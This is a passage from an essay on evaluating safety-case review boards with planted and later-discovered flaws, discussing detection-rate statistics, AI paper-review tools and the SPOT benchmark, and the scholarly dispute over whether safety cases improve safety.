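Even honest authors adapt to reviewers. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey of authors at one conference, 35% said the tool had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. The papers presumably improved, but the errors left in them were mostly ones the tool misses.

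Reviewers' detection rate can fall when authors repair their safety cases before submitting them, even though the cases are better and the reviewers are just as capable. Suppose a set of draft safety cases contains 80 contradictions, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 errors of reasoning, of which they catch 20%. The overall detection rate is 76%. Now suppose the authors first get an equally good review of their own and repair everything it finds. That leaves eight contradictions and 16 errors of reasoning. Even if the second review's misses are independent of the first's, it will catch only about ten of these 24 flaws, or 43%.

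A dishonest author is a bigger problem, because he can choose which weakness to leave in and where. Teo and colleagues also found that authors can still manipulate AI reviewers. A tester can limit what authors learn by keeping her answer keys private, replacing the flaws after each test, and giving detailed results only to the board. Litvak published his whole set and accepts that this ended its usefulness, but he points out that the exercise should be easy to repeat with ten new papers. Repeating it with safety cases is harder, because they are scarcer and longer.

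To find out whether authors are adapting to the board's comments, the person running the test could compare the board's detection rates on new flaws written by two groups, only one of which has seen the board's past comments. If the board catches a much smaller share of that group's flaws, an ordinary test overstates how often the board catches flaws in experienced authors' work.

### Why a miss says more than a catch

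A board that judges arguments well might reject 98% of copies with an obvious fatal flaw, such as a log in which Model M succeeds at half of its tasks. A board that can't judge reasoning, but notices contradictions if it happens to read the right pages, might reject 80% of them. A rejection is then only about 1.2 times as likely from the good board as from the bad one (0.98 ÷ 0.80), so the tester learns almost nothing from it. An acceptance is more informative because it is ten times as likely from the bad board (0.20 ÷ 0.02).

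Graydon and Holloway describe the same imbalance in tests of software safety standards. Researchers can check whether a standard meets a condition it needs to work, such as different assessors interpreting its requirements the same way. Such a check "can reveal problems but not show efficacy", because the standard may fail another condition that nobody knows about. Likewise, a review board must notice a fatal flaw in plain view to be effective, but passing that test doesn't show that it is.

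The imbalance can reverse when the flaw is subtle. Suppose the good board would reject 60% of the copies with the one-word change to Model M's tool lists, and the bad board would reject 10%. The good board is then six times as likely as the bad one to reject a copy, while the bad board is only 2.25 times as likely as the good one to accept it. A tester should therefore use obvious flaws to expose a careless board and subtle flaws to show that a board is good. Evidence that a board is good still depends on the five premises. For example, a board could become expert at comparing tool lists without getting better at noticing a missing hazard.

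A miss can also have an innocent explanation. The flaw may have done less harm than the tester thought, the reviewers may never have received the relevant page, or one of them may have been ill. If she has ruled these out and several boards or several cases give the same result, that is strong evidence that approval does not depend on soundness. The approved cases may still be sound, because the people who wrote them may have made no serious mistakes.

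### Checking against flaws that came to light later

A tester can avoid the question of whether planted flaws are realistic by using flaws found after approval. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built such a benchmark, called SPOT. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction. The best of the ten AI models they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. About a year later, Google's tool found 26 of the 29 errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science proofs.

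The improvement is smaller than it looks. The 21% covers every type of error, including duplicated images, on which o3 did very badly. o3 had already found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more generous scoring rule, and a newer model may have been trained on the retraction notices.

SPOT's errors are real but not a representative sample. Son and colleagues kept only errors that a reader could verify from the paper alone, which excluded images reused from other papers and mistakes visible only in the data or code. They also required the author to have admitted the error, and people admit to a wrong equation more readily than to an argument too weak for its conclusion. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated images, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment. The set therefore has hardly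 any errors comparable to the most doubtful step in the case for Model M, the inference from failure on 40 tasks to inability in the real world.

Papers with one known error may contain others, as Xi and colleagues note about withdrawn papers. The SPOT benchmark counts any report that doesn't match a known error as a false alarm, and by that rule only 6% of o3's reports were correct. Son and colleagues, who built SPOT, thought it highly unlikely that the rest included real errors. But when Bianchi's team checked a newer model's reports on other papers by hand, 83% were correct, so SPOT may have counted some real errors as false alarms.

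Testing a tool only on known failures also makes it easy to judge the tool in hindsight. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a preprint server could have caught more than half of the errors in these papers before submission by making a single AI call for each paper. That may be true, but the sample contains only papers that turned out to be wrong, and to judge the policy one would also need to know how many sound papers the tool would have objected to. In the two author surveys, only 56% and 65% of respondents described the tool's comments as mostly or entirely factual.

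Safety cases that experts re-read after an accident have a great advantage over scientific papers, because real officials decided to accept the complete document. But an investigator who knows that fuel reached a hot duct will turn straight to the page about the duct, and the flaw will seem more obvious than it was. Equally bad cases for systems that had no accident also go unexamined. A fairer exercise would mix the case for the system that failed with cases for similar systems that didn't, remove the names, and ask new reviewers which ones they would reject. This wouldn't work with the Nimrod, since safety engineers would recognise it even without the name.

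The most direct check would be whether systems with accepted safety cases have fewer accidents. But serious accidents are rare, and if 30 accepted systems run for a year without one, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per ten systems a year. There is also nothing to compare them with. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), no offshore installation could lawfully operate in British waters after 30 November 1995 unless HSE had accepted its safety case, so nobody can find out how many accidents the rejected installations would have had.

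### From a sound argument to a safe system

Even if accepted cases are sound, the systems they describe may not be safe. Graydon and Holloway illustrate this with a car radio that turns itself up as the car goes faster. The radio needs a data link to the engine's control unit, and an attacker might be able to reach the lights or brakes through that link. An argument that the radio's software meets its specification could be sound, and the car would still be less safe than one with an ordinary radio. A safety case should make a broader claim than this, but it can only cover the hazards and conditions its author chose to include.

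Graydon and Holloway mainly examine whether software safety standards "work", and they found no agreement on what that would mean. A standard could reduce uncertainty about the finished system, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the power to demand improvements. Aviation's good safety record, which people often cite as proof that its standards work, might instead be due to careful developers who both follow the standards and build safe aircraft. Several participants at the workshop behind the paper thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standards.

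Review may improve safety in ways that a detection rate doesn't measure. An engineer who expects a strict reviewer may think harder about the design and leave out a dangerous part. A board that misses most planted flaws could therefore still make systems safer, at least until engineers realise how little it notices.

### The dispute over whether safety cases work

Leveson's working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is the best-known attack on safety cases. Hawkins discusses her and other critics in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, and the weaknesses his own method is meant to address include confirmation bias and writing the case after the design is finished. In the mailing-list discussion, Leveson argued that engineers do not yet have the techniques to determine whether a design meets a broad safety goal, and that "review will not solve the problem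 when our analysis methods are inadequate". Until they do, she would prefer rules that require specific tasks such as hazard analysis, though she concedes that this approach isn't perfect either.

Leveson's most disputed claim is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. He also thinks she relies too heavily on the Nimrod case and says too little about the role of a competent regulator. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore regime, so he isn't a neutral judge. The data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show whether safety cases reduced accidents. He also cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that safety cases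 improved hazard identification, but that review examined perceived benefits.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the use of safety cases and reject criticism that assumes engineers only write the case at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, and they describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, adding that the same is true of most safety activities. Safety cases are very unlikely to have no effect at all, since they at least use money that could go to other safety work. For Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

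To answer it, they want researchers to describe rival accounts, some unflattering, of how safety cases affect what engineers do, and then look for evidence that favours one over another. Leveson has supplied one such account. A participant in the mailing-list discussion summarises her view as being that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias.

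A planted-flaw test could help settle this disagreement. Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a GSN safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that an aviation software standard requires. They would measure how well engineers understood the hazards and then count safety events over five years, which they admit would be expensive. A tester could instead describe the same software in all three formats, plant the same defect in each, and randomly assign each reviewer to one format. If Leveson is right about mindset, reviewers of the safety case should miss the defect more often than the other reviewers, especially when the argument around it is fluent. If the safety case helps people see how the evidence fits together, they should miss it less often.

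The value of a more rigorous argument may depend on the system. Habli and colleagues suggest that it would add very little for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but could reduce accidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. The tester would therefore need at least one familiar system and one novel one. She still wouldn't learn whether writing the safety case had changed the design. To find that out, Habli and colleagues recommend watching engineers at work in real companies.
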